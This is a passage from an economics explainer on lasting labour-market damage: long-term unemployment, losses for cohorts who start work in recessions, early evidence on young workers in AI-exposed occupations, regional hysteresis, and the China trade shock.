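Findings from statistical models of American and other data differ in a similar way. Lalive and colleagues list Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer among the studies that stress the effect of time out of work itself, known as duration dependence, and Ahn and Hamilton among those that stress differences between people. *Statistical Discrimination and Duration Dependence in a Semistructural Model* (Baydur and Xu, 2024) includes both in a model of the American labour market. In that model, the long-term unemployed find jobs much faster when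 employers no longer have reasons to screen applicants by time out of work.

Selection could account for anywhere from about two-fifths to more than four-fifths of the fall in job finding. Even at the top of that range, being out of work longer does some of the harm, and most of that harm seems to come in the first year.

### Whether people lose skills

None of these studies measures skill directly. The applicants in the résumé experiments are fictitious, so the experiments show only what employers believe about people with long gaps in employment. Employers could be right that these people have become less productive, or they could be using the gap to guess at differences that existed before the layoff.

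In the Swiss diaries, the share of interviews that led to an offer rose from 20 percent in the first month to 25 percent or more after a year. If skills faded badly, interviewers should notice and make fewer offers, so this is evidence against severe skill loss. The evidence is weak, though, because the employers who still interview people after a year may have lower requirements.

In a 2014 briefing paper, the Economic Policy Institute uses "productivity scarring" to mean a real loss of skills or contacts, and "signal scarring" to mean that employers treat a gap in employment as a warning. The two problems need different remedies. Training could restore a lost skill, but it would do little for a competent bookkeeper whose application employers don't read because of the gap.

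### The long-term unemployed after 2008

These questions became urgent after the financial crisis, when long-term unemployment in the United States reached a record. The Congressional Budget Office warned in 2012 of a cycle in which long spells of unemployment make employers reluctant to hire people, which lengthens the spells. If that happened on a large scale, some of the unemployment would remain after spending recovered.

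The Economic Policy Institute argued that weak demand was the main problem and that more spending was the best cure. It accepted that any involuntary job loss does lasting damage and that employers may discriminate against the long-term unemployed, but it found very little evidence that the damage is worse after a longer spell of unemployment.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. The institute counts as scarring only the harm that remains once a person is back in work. This excludes a lower chance of finding work, which is the harm the Congressional Budget Office feared. The institute's reading of the evidence could therefore be right even if being out of work for longer makes it considerably harder to get hired.

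Evidence on who becomes unemployed in a slump supports the weak-demand explanation. Mueller and Spinnewijn found that changes in the mix of jobseekers explain little of the rise and fall in job finding over the business cycle. Employers hire fewer jobseekers in bad years, even though those jobseekers are not very different from the ones in good years.

Evidence from the recovery gave each side some support. According to the institute's figures, the share of the labour force out of work for less than 27 weeks had returned to its January 2008 level of 4.0 percent by June 2014. The long-term rate was still 2.0 percent, more than twice its January 2008 level, as one would expect if employers were passing over people with long gaps in employment. But it kept falling as the labour market tightened, and Farber and colleagues put it at about 1.1 percent in 2017.

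But these totals don't track individuals. The long-term unemployment rate also falls when people stop looking for work, and the overall employment rate rose only from 59 percent in 2011 to 60 percent in 2017. An ageing population held the employment rate down, but some of the people who had been out of work longest in 2010 may never have worked again.

### When hiring recovers

Each explanation implies something different about how the long-term unemployed fare when employers start hiring again.

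| Explanation | Expected effect of a recovery |
|---|---|
| Selection | Everyone's chances rise, but people who were always slow to find work remain slow. |
| Screening by employers | The newly unemployed gain most, so the penalty for a long gap grows. |
| Employers prefer the shortest gap | The penalty shrinks because fewer recent job losers are competing. |
| Lost skills | Chances rise, but the penalty lasts until people retrain or get back into practice. |
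| Discouragement | People apply more once employers respond, and the penalty shrinks. |

Both the first American experiment and the Swedish reports found larger penalties for long unemployment in tight markets, which supports the screening explanation. The long-term unemployed are not necessarily worse off in those markets, because callbacks are more common when hiring is strong, but they may not gain much. When Kroft and colleagues sorted cities by unemployment rate, applicants with long gaps did better in the stronger markets. When they sorted cities by vacancies per jobseeker, or by how much unemployment had risen since 2008, that advantage disappeared after eight to ten months out of work.

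Selection gives more reason for optimism, because a slump leaves many employable people among the long-term unemployed. In the worked example, if hiring returned to normal after a year at half the usual rate, 13.4 percent of those still looking would find work in the next month, compared with 10.2 percent of people who had been looking for a year in normal times. This assumes employers take into account that the gap began in a slump. If they treated it like a gap from a good year, they would turn down some people who would otherwise have found work quickly, and the slump would continue to reduce those people's chances of a job after it had ended.

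## Starting a career when few employers are hiring

A slump also harms people who don't yet have a job. When employers stop hiring but lay nobody off, their existing staff are fairly safe, and much of the harm falls on people leaving school or university that year. The government's survey of displaced workers misses them because it covers only lost jobs, and most of them have worked too little to qualify for unemployment insurance.

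*The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults* (von Wachter, 2020) reviews about fifteen years of research on people who start work in weak labour markets. Americans' earnings roughly double in their first ten years of work, and the average person has seven employers in that time, so a bad start interrupts the fastest growth of a career. Each extra percentage point of unemployment lowers new entrants' initial earnings by about 3.8 percent, compared with about 2 percent for workers in general.

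### Comparing lucky and unlucky years

Researchers compare people who started work in years and places with different unemployment rates. For a person i who entered work in state s in year g, a typical equation for earnings in a later year t is

y(i,t) = α + γ(e) + β(e) × U(s,g) + θ(t) + λ(s) + ε(i,t)

Here y is the logarithm of earnings, e is the number of years since entry, and U(s,g) is the unemployment rate in the state and year of entry. γ(e) is the normal growth of pay with experience, θ(t) captures whatever affects the whole country in a given year, λ(s) captures whatever affects a given state in every year, and the last term is everything else. The coefficients β(0), β(1), β(2) and so on give the earnings loss per percentage point of unemployment at entry for each year of the career, so they show how fast the loss fades.

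Suppose unemployment rises by four percentage points in one state and by one point in another, and entrants' pay falls by 9 percent in the first and 3 percent in the second. The extra three points of unemployment then lower pay by a further 6 percentage points, or 2 for each point of unemployment.

The equation leaves out unemployment after the year of entry, so β also includes the effects of the weak years that usually follow a bad one. When researchers add later unemployment rates to the equation, most of the lasting loss still comes from conditions in the first year.

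A bigger problem is that people partly choose when and where to start work. Some stay in education until the slump is over, and others move to a state with more jobs. If the most able do this, those who enter the weak market would have earned less anyway, and the estimated loss from starting in a weak market is too large.

Researchers get round this by using the unemployment rate that people would have faced if they had not reacted to the slump. Schwandt and von Wachter (2018), in *Unlucky Cohorts*, work it out from the year and state of birth. Take Californians born in 1980, and suppose that 60 percent finish education at 18 and the rest at 22. Suppose also that 20 percent of such a cohort normally live in Nevada by age 18, and 25 percent by age 22. Their expected unemployment rate at entry is

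0.6 × (0.8 × California 1998 + 0.2 × Nevada 1998) + 0.4 × (0.75 × California 2002 + 0.25 × Nevada 2002)

The shares are long-run averages, so they don't change when people flee a particular slump. The estimated losses were similar with this rate and the ordinary one, which suggests that people's choices about when and where to start work do little to distort the results.

### How large the loss is

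The best-known early estimate, also the largest, comes from Kahn (2010), *The long-term labor market consequences of graduating from college*, which followed white men who graduated from American colleges between 1979 and 1989. According to The New Republic's *What's the Cost of Graduating in 2009?*, Kahn found that initial wages fell 6 to 7 percent for each percentage-point rise in the national unemployment rate, and that the loss was still statistically significant 15 years later.

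Later studies with more data found smaller losses. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) linked Canadian graduates to their employers from 1982 to 1999 and found that graduating in a recession initially reduced annual earnings by about 9 percent. Kahn's later work with Altonji and Speer covers American graduates from 1974 to 2011. It found a first-year loss of 10 percent for a four-point rise in unemployment, and an average loss of 1.8 percent a year over ten years, according to Equitable Growth's *Are the advantages of a college degree declining?* Schwandt and von Wachter studied everyone who entered the American labour market from 1976 to 2015, including people without degrees.

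| Study | Entrants | Initial loss per point of unemployment | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn | White male US graduates, 1979–1989 | 6–7% | At least 15 years |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Canadian graduates | About 2% | About 10 years |
| Altonji, Kahn and Speer | US graduates, 1974–2011 | 2.5% | Mostly the first few years |
| Schwandt and von Wachter | All US entrants, 1976–2015 | About 3.7% | 10 years or slightly more |

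Kahn's figure comes from a small survey and one deep recession, so the lower estimates are probably a better guide to what a typical slump does to graduates.

Schwandt and von Wachter estimate that a moderate recession, one that raises unemployment by three percentage points, lowers new entrants' earnings by 11 percent at first and by 2.6 percent ten years later. If the loss fades at a constant rate, it halves about every five years. The total comes to roughly 60 percent of one year's earnings, which is probably too low because the earnings figures leave out people who earned nothing all year. Fewer entrants have jobs at first, but employment recovers after four or five years, and the rest of the loss comes from lower hourly pay.

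Von Wachter concludes that the effect on earnings fades after ten to fifteen years, and takes longest after deep recessions. If unemployment rises by five points, the average entrant loses 9 percent of earnings over the first ten years, or about three-quarters of a year's pay. Graduates lose 5 percent, and the least educated about 13 percent. Davis and von Wachter estimate that men laid off from steady jobs in very weak labour markets lose far more, 2.8 years of earnings. But the figure for entrants is an average over a whole cohort, including everyone who found a good job straight away.

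Soldiers' re-enlistment decisions suggest that people take losses of this size seriously. Von Wachter cites Borgschulte and Martorell's estimate that soldiers would give up 5 to 7.5 percent of their earnings to avoid returning to civilian life in a recession that raised unemployment by five percentage points.

### Catching up by changing employers

Oreopoulos and colleagues used data on who employed Canadian graduates to trace how they recovered from a poor start. Those who graduated in a slump started at lower-paying firms. For about five years they changed jobs more often than usual, moving to better employers. After that they tended to stay at the same firm, where their pay continued to recover.

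The simplest theories of careers don't predict this pattern. If pay depended only on general skills learned at work, graduates who worked steadily through a slump would lose little. They would catch up in three or four years if pay depended only on how long they had been looking for better offers. Oreopoulos and colleagues combine the two theories. In their model, workers first look for a good firm and then build up skills that are useful only there, so someone who finds the right firm three years late is still behind. Looking for a new job also gets harder as people marry, have children and buy homes.

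Graduates whose college and subject predicted high pay recovered within a few years, but those with the lowest predicted pay could lose out permanently. Sablik explains in *Are New Graduates Left Behind in a Recession?* that, in the model, even these graduates would eventually catch up if changing jobs did not get harder with age. Moving to another region speeds up recovery for graduates but not for less educated entrants, whose initial losses are larger.

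Graduates can find it harder to leave their first occupation than their first employer. Stanford MBAs who graduated in bad years were less likely to go into investment banking, and economists who finished their doctorates in bad years were less likely to get academic posts. Both differences were permanent. In Japan, most graduates get regular jobs through recruitment fairs at the end of university, and those who don't get one in a bad year can't return. Many then spend years in unstable or part-time work, even if companies are hiring the next year's graduates.

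### Losses that outlast the pay gap

Rothstein (2020), in *The Lost Generation?*, found that wage losses fade within ten years but that some of the loss of employment does not. The data cover American graduates aged 22 to 40 between 1979 and 2019. Rothstein divided their employment rate into three main parts:

employment rate = effect of age + effect of the calendar year + effect of the cohort

For each extra percentage point of national unemployment when a graduating year entered the job market, its employment rate was about 0.07 percentage points lower for as long as the data follow it. This lasting difference is called the cohort effect. After a recession that raised unemployment by five points, it would put about an extra one graduate in 300 out of work at any given time up to age 40. Losses were larger in the first few years.

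Rothstein's finding of a lasting loss seems to contradict Schwandt and von Wachter, who found that employment recovered. But their equation for average outcomes includes a constant for each graduating year, which absorbs any loss that a whole national cohort carries through its career. Rothstein treats that constant as the outcome to explain. The evidence for a permanent loss is not strong, though, because it rests on about 35 national cohorts. When Rothstein looked for the same effect in differences between states, the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish 0.07 from zero.

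Graduates who entered the labour market after 2008 did much worse than this pattern predicts. The effects seen in past recessions account for only about half of the fall in employment among the cohorts of 2009 to 2012. The decline began with people who entered around 2005, before the recession, and continued among those who entered during the recovery. Rothstein estimates that the 2017 entrants' employment rate was 4.4 to 5.0 percentage points below the 1990s trend. Part of that gap reflects how well older graduates were doing in the same years. Adjusted only for age, employment fell by 1.8 points between the 2004 and 2010 cohorts and then levelled off. On either measure, something besides a weak job market at entry was reducing young graduates' employment long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

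Some of the damage appears later in life, which is another reason to doubt that it ends after fifteen years. Schwandt and von Wachter (2020), in *Socio-Economic Decline and Death*, followed Americans who came of age in the deep recession of the early 1980s. From their late thirties, they died at higher rates than people who had entered the labour market in better years, and the gap widened in their forties. The causes included heart disease, liver disease, lung cancer and drug overdoses. They also had fewer children, and were more likely to have divorced and to live alone.

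People who started their careers when few employers were hiring saw their earnings fall behind again in middle age. One possible reason is that those who reached a good employer late have fewer years of service, which makes them more likely to be laid off in the next round of cuts. Poor health could also reduce earnings, or low earnings could harm health. Most of this evidence comes from one severe recession, and nobody can yet check whether the pattern holds for people who started work after 2008.

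### Young workers in AI-exposed jobs since 2022

In the low-hiring labour market since 2022, economists have looked for signs that AI is closing off entry-level jobs in some careers. They usually compare occupations by *AI exposure*, a score for how much of the work current AI systems could do or assist with.

The most prominent of these studies, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. It tracks the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. It sorts occupations into fifths by AI exposure and compares workers of the same age. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers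 in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent. Young people also did not leave exposed jobs more often. Separations, which include layoffs and resignations, fell across all jobs, and they fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as elsewhere. The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, so a survey of displaced workers would have missed most of it.

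The gap has grown more slowly than the headlines suggest. The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a decline of 13 percent, and a later version reported 16 percent. Both figures allowed for changes that affected a whole firm, such as a hiring freeze. The 19 percent figure includes no such adjustment, and without it the shortfall was already 15 percent in July 2025. The unadjusted comparison needs fewer assumptions, but it also counts young people who lost out because they tend to apply to firms that were cutting back for other reasons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find declines when they adjust for this, but the size and precision of their estimates now depend more on how they adjust.

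They do not claim that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give several reasons for caution, one of which is education. In a separate comparison of the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, employment of young workers fell by 18 points more in the most exposed fifth. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The smaller figure is closer to the truth if graduates were having trouble for other reasons, as Rothstein's results suggest. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of its real effect.

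The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Young workers' employment in them, relative to the least exposed occupations, rose by about 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level. David Deming, an economist quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), thinks junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and suspects remote work as a cause.

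It is also unclear how well ADP's clients represent the country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey. The results match closely in professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers in exposed jobs doing better than their peers.

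### Why graduate unemployment did not jump

If employers are closing entry-level jobs, new graduates should have more trouble finding work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for evidence of this in the government's monthly household survey. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education, and compared June to August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years. Using the same months matters because unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher in summer, when new graduates start looking for work.

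They found no significant rise in the summer of 2026, either on its own or relative to older graduates and to young people without degrees. Including the "sidelined unemployed", their term for graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, added nearly two points to the unemployment rate but did not produce a significant rise either. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people both with and without degrees, and takes this as a sign that AI is probably not the main cause.

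These results fit the payroll study better than they first appear to. About 57 percent of the young workers in the ADP data were in the two most exposed fifths in November 2022. Per 1,000 young workers, the changes since then are as follows.

| | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 570 | 507 |
| Less exposed occupations | 430 | 473 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 |

Exposed occupations lost 63 young workers, but other occupations gained 43. Even if all the remaining 20 were looking for work, the unemployment rate would rise by only about two percentage points over three and a half years. Some of those 20 have probably stayed in education or taken jobs at firms outside the data. A household survey that reaches a limited number of recent graduates each month could easily miss a change of that size.

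The comparisons also differ. Fairlie and Wu tested whether the summer of 2026 was worse than the four before it. If hiring has been weakening since late 2022, most of those earlier summers were already affected, so 2026 would not stand out. Many exposed jobs, such as bank teller and receptionist, don't require a degree, so a comparison group of young people without degrees is affected too.

Entrants can be harmed even when unemployment is low. A graduate who manages a shop instead of becoming a programmer is employed, but the recession studies suggest that much of the lasting loss comes from starting in a worse job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in starting pay in exposed occupations, but that finding covers only people who were hired into them.

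### What the recession estimates would predict

Graduates' own unemployment rate is probably a better guide to the 2026 cohort's losses than the overall rate, which can hide weak hiring. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that graduates' unemployment reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, a rise of 1.6 points. Recession studies instead measure losses per point of overall unemployment. By that measure, the initial loss implied for the cohort is less than 1 percent, because February's overall rate of 4.4 percent was about 0.2 points above the Congressional Budget Office's long-run estimate of the natural rate.

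Rothstein's estimates imply that each extra point of national unemployment lowers the employment rate of graduates aged 22 and 23 by 1.16 points in the same year. If the 1.6-point rise in unemployment meant an equal fall in that employment rate, the fall would be typical of a slump that raised national unemployment by about 1.4 points (1.6 divided by 1.16). Multiplying the earlier estimates for graduates by 1.4 therefore gives a rough prediction.

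| Outcome for 2026 graduates | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| Earnings in the first year | About 3% |
| Total over ten years | About 11% of one year's pay |
| Employment rate up to age 40 | About 0.1 points |

A few people could have much larger losses than these averages show. If the 63 in every 1,000 who are missing from exposed occupations each earned 20 percent less elsewhere, average earnings for the whole group would fall by only 1.3 percent.

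The prediction also depends on hiring recovering, because the estimates come from recessions in which it did. Canadian graduates caught up by moving to better employers once those employers had vacancies again. If AI does the work that firms used to give to beginners, those vacancies may never reappear, and we would have no reason to expect the loss to halve every five years. A 3 percent loss lasting a forty-year career would cost about half a year's pay, discounted at 5 percent a year, or roughly five times the figure in the table.

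A permanent loss of entry-level jobs would also be hard to detect by comparing cohorts, because the comparison requires some cohorts that started in better years. If every later cohort faced the same shortage, people who started work in 2026 would appear to have lost nothing compared with those who started in 2032, although both groups might earn less than people who started in 2019.

Firms may have reason to hire beginners again. In the payroll data, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the more exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent, so employers still want experienced staff there, and those staff will eventually need trained replacements. Young people may also build good careers in less exposed occupations, where their numbers are growing. Whether they do depends on what those jobs pay in ten years' time. It is too early to tell, because the oldest of the workers who were 22 to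 25 in November 2022 are only now approaching 30.

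## Places where employment stays low after recessions

If slumps do lasting harm to laid-off workers and new entrants, employment should still be lower years later in the places where the slump was worst. National figures can't settle whether this happens, because too much else changes over the same years. In *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession*, Yagan (2017) notes that American unemployment rose from 5 to 10 percent after 2007 and was back at 5 percent in 2015, but the employment rate fell by 3.6 percentage points over those eight years. Ageing explains less than half of the fall. The recession might explain the rest, or new technology and foreign competition might have removed the same jobs without it.

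Comparing places helps separate these explanations. All American towns face the same national trends in technology and trade, but recessions hit some of them much harder than others. Between 2007 and 2009, unemployment rose by 6.0 percentage points in Phoenix and by 2.6 points in San Antonio. If national trends alone explained low employment after the recession, people in Phoenix should have been as likely to work in 2015 as similar people in San Antonio. The comparison has to be between similar people because a national trend can do more damage in a town with many factory or construction jobs.

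### Recovery through migration

For years the standard view was that places recover from slumps because people move. In *Regional Evolutions*, Blanchard and Katz (1992) found that when a state's employment unexpectedly fell by 1 percent relative to the rest of the country, its unemployment rate rose by about 0.3 points in the first year and its participation rate fell by about 0.2 points. Both effects disappeared within five to seven years.

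Employment kept falling for about four years and settled 1.3 percent below its old path, but by then enough people had moved away to bring the employment rate back to normal.

Timothy Bartik had already found a small lasting effect on unemployment in data on metropolitan areas. Blanchard and Katz thought this implausible, because states where employment had grown slowly for decades did not have clearly higher unemployment. They accepted that some older workers might retire early after a slump and never return, but thought those workers would have retired within seven years anyway.

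### Tracking people from 2007 to 2015

States recovered less fully after the recession of 2007 to 2009. Yagan compared the 26 states that had the worst unexpected job losses to the other states. By 2015 the difference in unemployment between the two groups was back to normal, but the employment rate in the hard-hit states, relative to the other states, was still 1.7 percentage points lower than before the recession. Slower migration doesn't explain the lower employment rate, since population had shifted about as much as Blanchard and Katz would have predicted.

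This gap alone doesn't prove that the recession kept anyone out of work. Living costs fell in the hard-hit places, which may have led retired and disabled people to move there or stay. Many of these places had also had housing booms that drew in construction workers, whose prospects may have been getting worse everywhere. Yagan therefore tracked individuals over time and compared them by where they had lived in 2007 rather than where they lived in 2015.

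The data are tax records for about 1.36 million American citizens who were 30 to 49 years old at the start of 2007. Yagan counts people as employed in a year if an employer reported paying them anything at all, including as contractors. The equation is

y(i) = β × shock(c) + θ(g) + ε(i)

Here y(i) is 1 if person i worked in 2015 and 0 if not, minus the share of the years 1999 to 2006 in which that person worked. The shock is the rise in unemployment from 2007 to 2009 in c, the area where the person lived in 2007. θ(g) is a constant for each group of people with the same age and industry and similar earnings in 2006, so the equation in effect compares a 40-year-old restaurant worker in Phoenix with one in San Antonio who earned about as much. ε(i) is everything else that affects y(i).

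The estimate of β is −0.393, meaning that for each extra percentage point of local unemployment in the recession, a person was about 0.4 percentage points less likely to work at all in 2015. The difference between Phoenix and San Antonio is about 13 people in every 1,000. Average earnings in 2015, counting people who earned nothing, were also $997 lower for each extra point.

Most of the missing workers seem to have left the labour force. Local unemployment rates had nearly converged by 2015, and adjusting for the remaining differences reduces the estimate only to −0.366. Low earners and older people in the sample were most affected.

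Employment in harder-hit and other places shows no sign of diverging before the recession, which supports comparing them, but the size of the estimate depends on the base years. It shrinks to −0.316 when measured against 1999 to 2001 alone and grows to −0.507 against 2004 to 2006.

Workers in the same industry may still have different skills in different towns, so Yagan repeated the comparison among 866,000 employees of retail chains. A supermarket chain, for example, employs people to do much the same work everywhere. When he compared people of the same age and pay at the same chain, the estimate was −0.359.

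Yagan also tested whether hard-hit places did worse only because more people there lost their jobs. This test looked only at about a million people who had lost jobs in mass layoffs in 2008 or 2009. Because all of them had been laid off, a higher layoff rate could not explain why those in hard-hit places did worse. The estimate for this group was larger, at −0.577. A layoff therefore did more harm in a weaker local market, which is consistent with Davis and von Wachter's finding that layoffs cost workers more when national unemployment is high.

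The 0.4 figure is probably at the high end. Yagan (2019), the published version under the same title, puts the loss at "over 0.3 percentage points". A later study by Rinz covers a wider range of ages and finds smaller effects, mainly because people born between 1981 and 1996 recovered faster.

### Five recessions and a biased method

Yagan's comparison of states suggested that the recession of 2007 to 2009 was unusual. Six years after the recessions of the early 1980s, the gap in employment rates between hard-hit and other states had closed by 78 percent, compared with 33 percent after 2009. But *The Evolution of Local Labor Markets after Recessions* (Hershbein and Stuart, 2023) found lasting gaps between metropolitan areas after all five recessions between 1973 and 2009.

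For each year before and after a recession, they estimated how much an area's employment, population and earnings had changed compared with areas that lost fewer jobs. They allowed for region and earlier population growth, since the South and West were growing anyway. The table gives their average results for an area that lost 10 percent more of its jobs in the recession than another, about the difference between a badly hit and a lightly hit area in 2007 to 2009.

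| Outcome seven to nine years after the low point | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Employment | −11% |
| Population aged 15 and over | −5.8% |
| Employment rate | −3.4 points |

Population did fall, as Blanchard and Katz had said, but only enough to offset about half of the lost jobs. It also fell for a different reason. Tax data for the two most recent recessions show that fewer people moved into hard-hit areas, while the number moving out went down. The people Yagan studied were also no more likely to leave if their area had been hit badly.

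The people who stay away from hard-hit places are mostly young, according to the American Economic Association's *The distributional consequences of recessions* (2024), so these places grow older. Hershbein and Stuart calculate that changes in age structure would produce about 40 percent of the long-run fall in the employment rate, which would leave roughly 2 of the 3.4 points unexplained by age. Their employment rate counts jobs rather than people with jobs, so it would also change if more or fewer people held two jobs.

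They think earlier studies found full recovery because of a statistical bias. Blanchard and Katz used a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each year's employment and participation from the previous years'. Researchers estimate the effect ten years after a shock by applying these equations repeatedly. With only a short run of data, this makes losses seem to fade too fast, because the method estimates each state's normal level from the same few years. A lasting fall lowers that estimate, so the state appears to be returning to normal.

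A small error in the estimated share of a loss that survives each year becomes large when compounded. If a loss is permanent, so the true share is 1, but the estimate is 0.8, the calculation would show only 11 percent of the loss remaining after ten years (0.8^10) instead of all of it.

Hershbein and Stuart tested this on simulated states where they had made the fall in the employment rate permanent. With 15 years of data, roughly what Blanchard and Katz had, the older method falsely showed 89 percent of the loss recovered after ten years. Even with a century of data, it showed a quarter recovered. Their own method, which measures each later year directly, did not have this bias.

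The simulation shows that the older method could have missed a permanent loss, but it doesn't show that one occurred. Applying both methods to actual states gives better evidence. The older method still shows full recovery when applied to more recent data, while the newer one shows a lasting gap, so the difference in results comes from the methods rather than the places or years studied.

### Whether the gaps had closed by 2019

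Hershbein and Stuart found that the employment rates of harder-hit areas had not caught up by 2019 after any of the five recessions, including the one that ended 44 years earlier, in 1975. A single recession probably doesn't explain a gap that long, because later recessions hit many of the same places. Detroit and Chicago, for example, did worse than the typical area in all five. The estimates for the first decade after each recession are more reliable, and they hardly change when Hershbein and Stuart account for the severity of earlier recessions.

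*Recessions and Local Labor Market Hysteresis* called the employment losses "permanent" in its 2020 version but "persistent", a safer word, in its 2023 version.

Yagan's data end in 2015, too early to show how long the individual losses lasted. The national employment rate for people aged 25 to 54 rose by 1.6 percentage points in 2016 and 2017, and Yagan accepts that some of those who had dropped out may have been returning. But a national recovery can raise employment everywhere without narrowing the gaps between places. Hershbein and Stuart's figures stop just before the pandemic, so they can't show whether the strong hiring that followed it narrowed those gaps.

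### Lost skills or missing jobs

Yagan could not tell whether the people in the study had stopped working because long unemployment had eroded their skills and habits or because their areas still had too few jobs. Both explanations fit the finding that most of the extra people out of work in 2015 had been laid off and then had no earnings for several years.

Yagan found evidence against some other explanations. If people were waiting for a job that paid as well as the one they had lost, the effect should have been small among shop workers and people who had earned nothing in 2006, but it was large in both groups. Disability benefits may have drawn some people out of work for good, since about a third of the extra people out of work received them in 2015, but that share is very uncertain, and the added benefits replaced only about 2 percent of the lost earnings.

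Hershbein and Stuart found that fewer people moved to places where employment stayed low after a recession, even though house prices there had fallen. They also found fewer jobs in every major sector and lower hourly wages. If jobs had been plentiful and local people had merely lost their skills, newcomers who had not spent years unemployed there should have come to take the jobs. These findings suggest that employers in these places wanted fewer workers for a long time, although some people may have lost skills as well.

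Studying people who moved away would be a more direct test. If someone who left a hard-hit area in 2015 for reasons unrelated to work soon found a job elsewhere, the problem was local demand, but if they still couldn't find one, it was more likely lost skills or employers' distrust of a long gap in employment. Yagan suggests a study of this kind but did not carry one out.

### Chinese imports and jobs that did not return

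Some causes of job loss, unlike recessions, do not end. Chinese exports to the United States surged after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and many American factories closed or cut back. Economists had expected workers to move fairly smoothly into other industries and regions, but *The China shock*, by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, reports that this expectation was badly wrong. A later paper, *Places versus people*, by Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), followed both the affected areas and their workers until 2019.

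They measured each area's exposure by how many of its jobs were in industries where Chinese imports grew between 2000 and 2007. American imports might also have risen because of changes in American demand, so they predicted each area's exposure from China's exports to eight other rich countries. The table shows the effect of being one standard deviation more exposed, a typical difference between areas.

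| Relative change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs, per 100 working-age adults in 2000 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs, per 100 working-age adults in 2000 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs, per 100 working-age adults in 2000 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate, in percentage points | −1.4 | −1.0 |

Factory job losses kept growing long after the surge in imports had slowed, and by 2019 they amounted to about one factory job in seven. But other employers, mainly in health care, education, shops and restaurants, eventually added more than twice as many jobs as the factories had lost.

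The employment rate stayed lower because the population grew faster than the number of jobs. In round numbers, if an area with 100 adults and 75 jobs gains 4 adults and 2 jobs, its employment rate falls from 75 to 74 percent. The estimated fall in the employment rate by 2019 has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, so the true fall may have been zero.

Most of the new jobs went to people who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American job. In 2010, the employment rate of the original factory workers was almost a percentage point lower than that of factory workers in less exposed areas. Most of that gap had closed by 2019, but many of the original workers were now in lower-paying industries, and those who had started on low or middling pay were less likely to have moved up to high pay. They were also less likely to have taken a job in another area.

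Recessions and Chinese competition seem to have had opposite effects on the number of jobs. Places hit hard by a recession still had relatively fewer jobs in every sector a decade later, after the recession had ended. By 2019, places exposed to Chinese imports had relatively more jobs, even though the competition continued. Autor and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that former factory workers stayed in the area as they aged and that their pensions and public health insurance paid for new jobs in local health care. If they are right, the recovery depended partly on money from outside the area, which a country that lost the same share of its jobs everywhere could not count on.

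### From two towns to a country

These studies measure how much worse some places did than others, not how many jobs the country lost as a whole. For example, suppose a recession raises unemployment by 6 percentage points in town A and 2 points in town B, each with 1,000 adults, and ten years later A has 40 fewer jobs than B. The same gap can occur with very different national job losses.

| | Jobs in A | Jobs in B | Total |
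|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recession | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Only A has a lasting loss | 560 | 600 | 1,160 |
| Jobs move from A to B | 580 | 620 | 1,200 |
| Both have lasting losses | 540 | 580 | 1,120 |

A researcher comparing the towns would find a gap of 40 jobs in each of the last three rows, even though the national loss is 40 jobs in one row, zero in another and 80 in the other.

To get a national figure, the researcher has to make an assumption about job losses in town B. The simplest is that a place where unemployment did not rise would have lost no jobs. The gap of 40 jobs is 4 percent of each town's adults, and A's unemployment rose by 4 points more than B's, so each point of increase in unemployment lowers employment by 1 point. A would then have lost 60 jobs and B 20, as in the bottom row. The data fit that row no better than the other two.

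Yagan made the same calculation for the United States and called it "naive". National unemployment rose by 4.63 percentage points, so with an effect of 0.393, the lasting loss of employment would be 1.8 points. Employment among people of the ages studied had fallen by 2.4 points more than ageing would explain, so the recession would account for 76 percent of that fall. With an effect of 0.3, the share would be 58 percent.

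The true share could be higher or lower. Firms can move work from Phoenix to San Antonio more easily than out of the country, so the employment gap between two cities may include jobs that moved within the country. On the other hand, people can move away from a local slump more easily than from a national one. National data are therefore also needed to judge whether a slump lowers employment in a whole country.

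The 2.1 extra jobs per 100 adults in the exposed areas are again measured relative to less exposed areas, so they do not mean that Chinese imports created jobs in the United States. If competition from China also reduced employment in the less exposed areas, for example because laid-off factory workers bought less from firms there, the comparison would leave out that loss.

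## Whether a slump can raise unemployment for good

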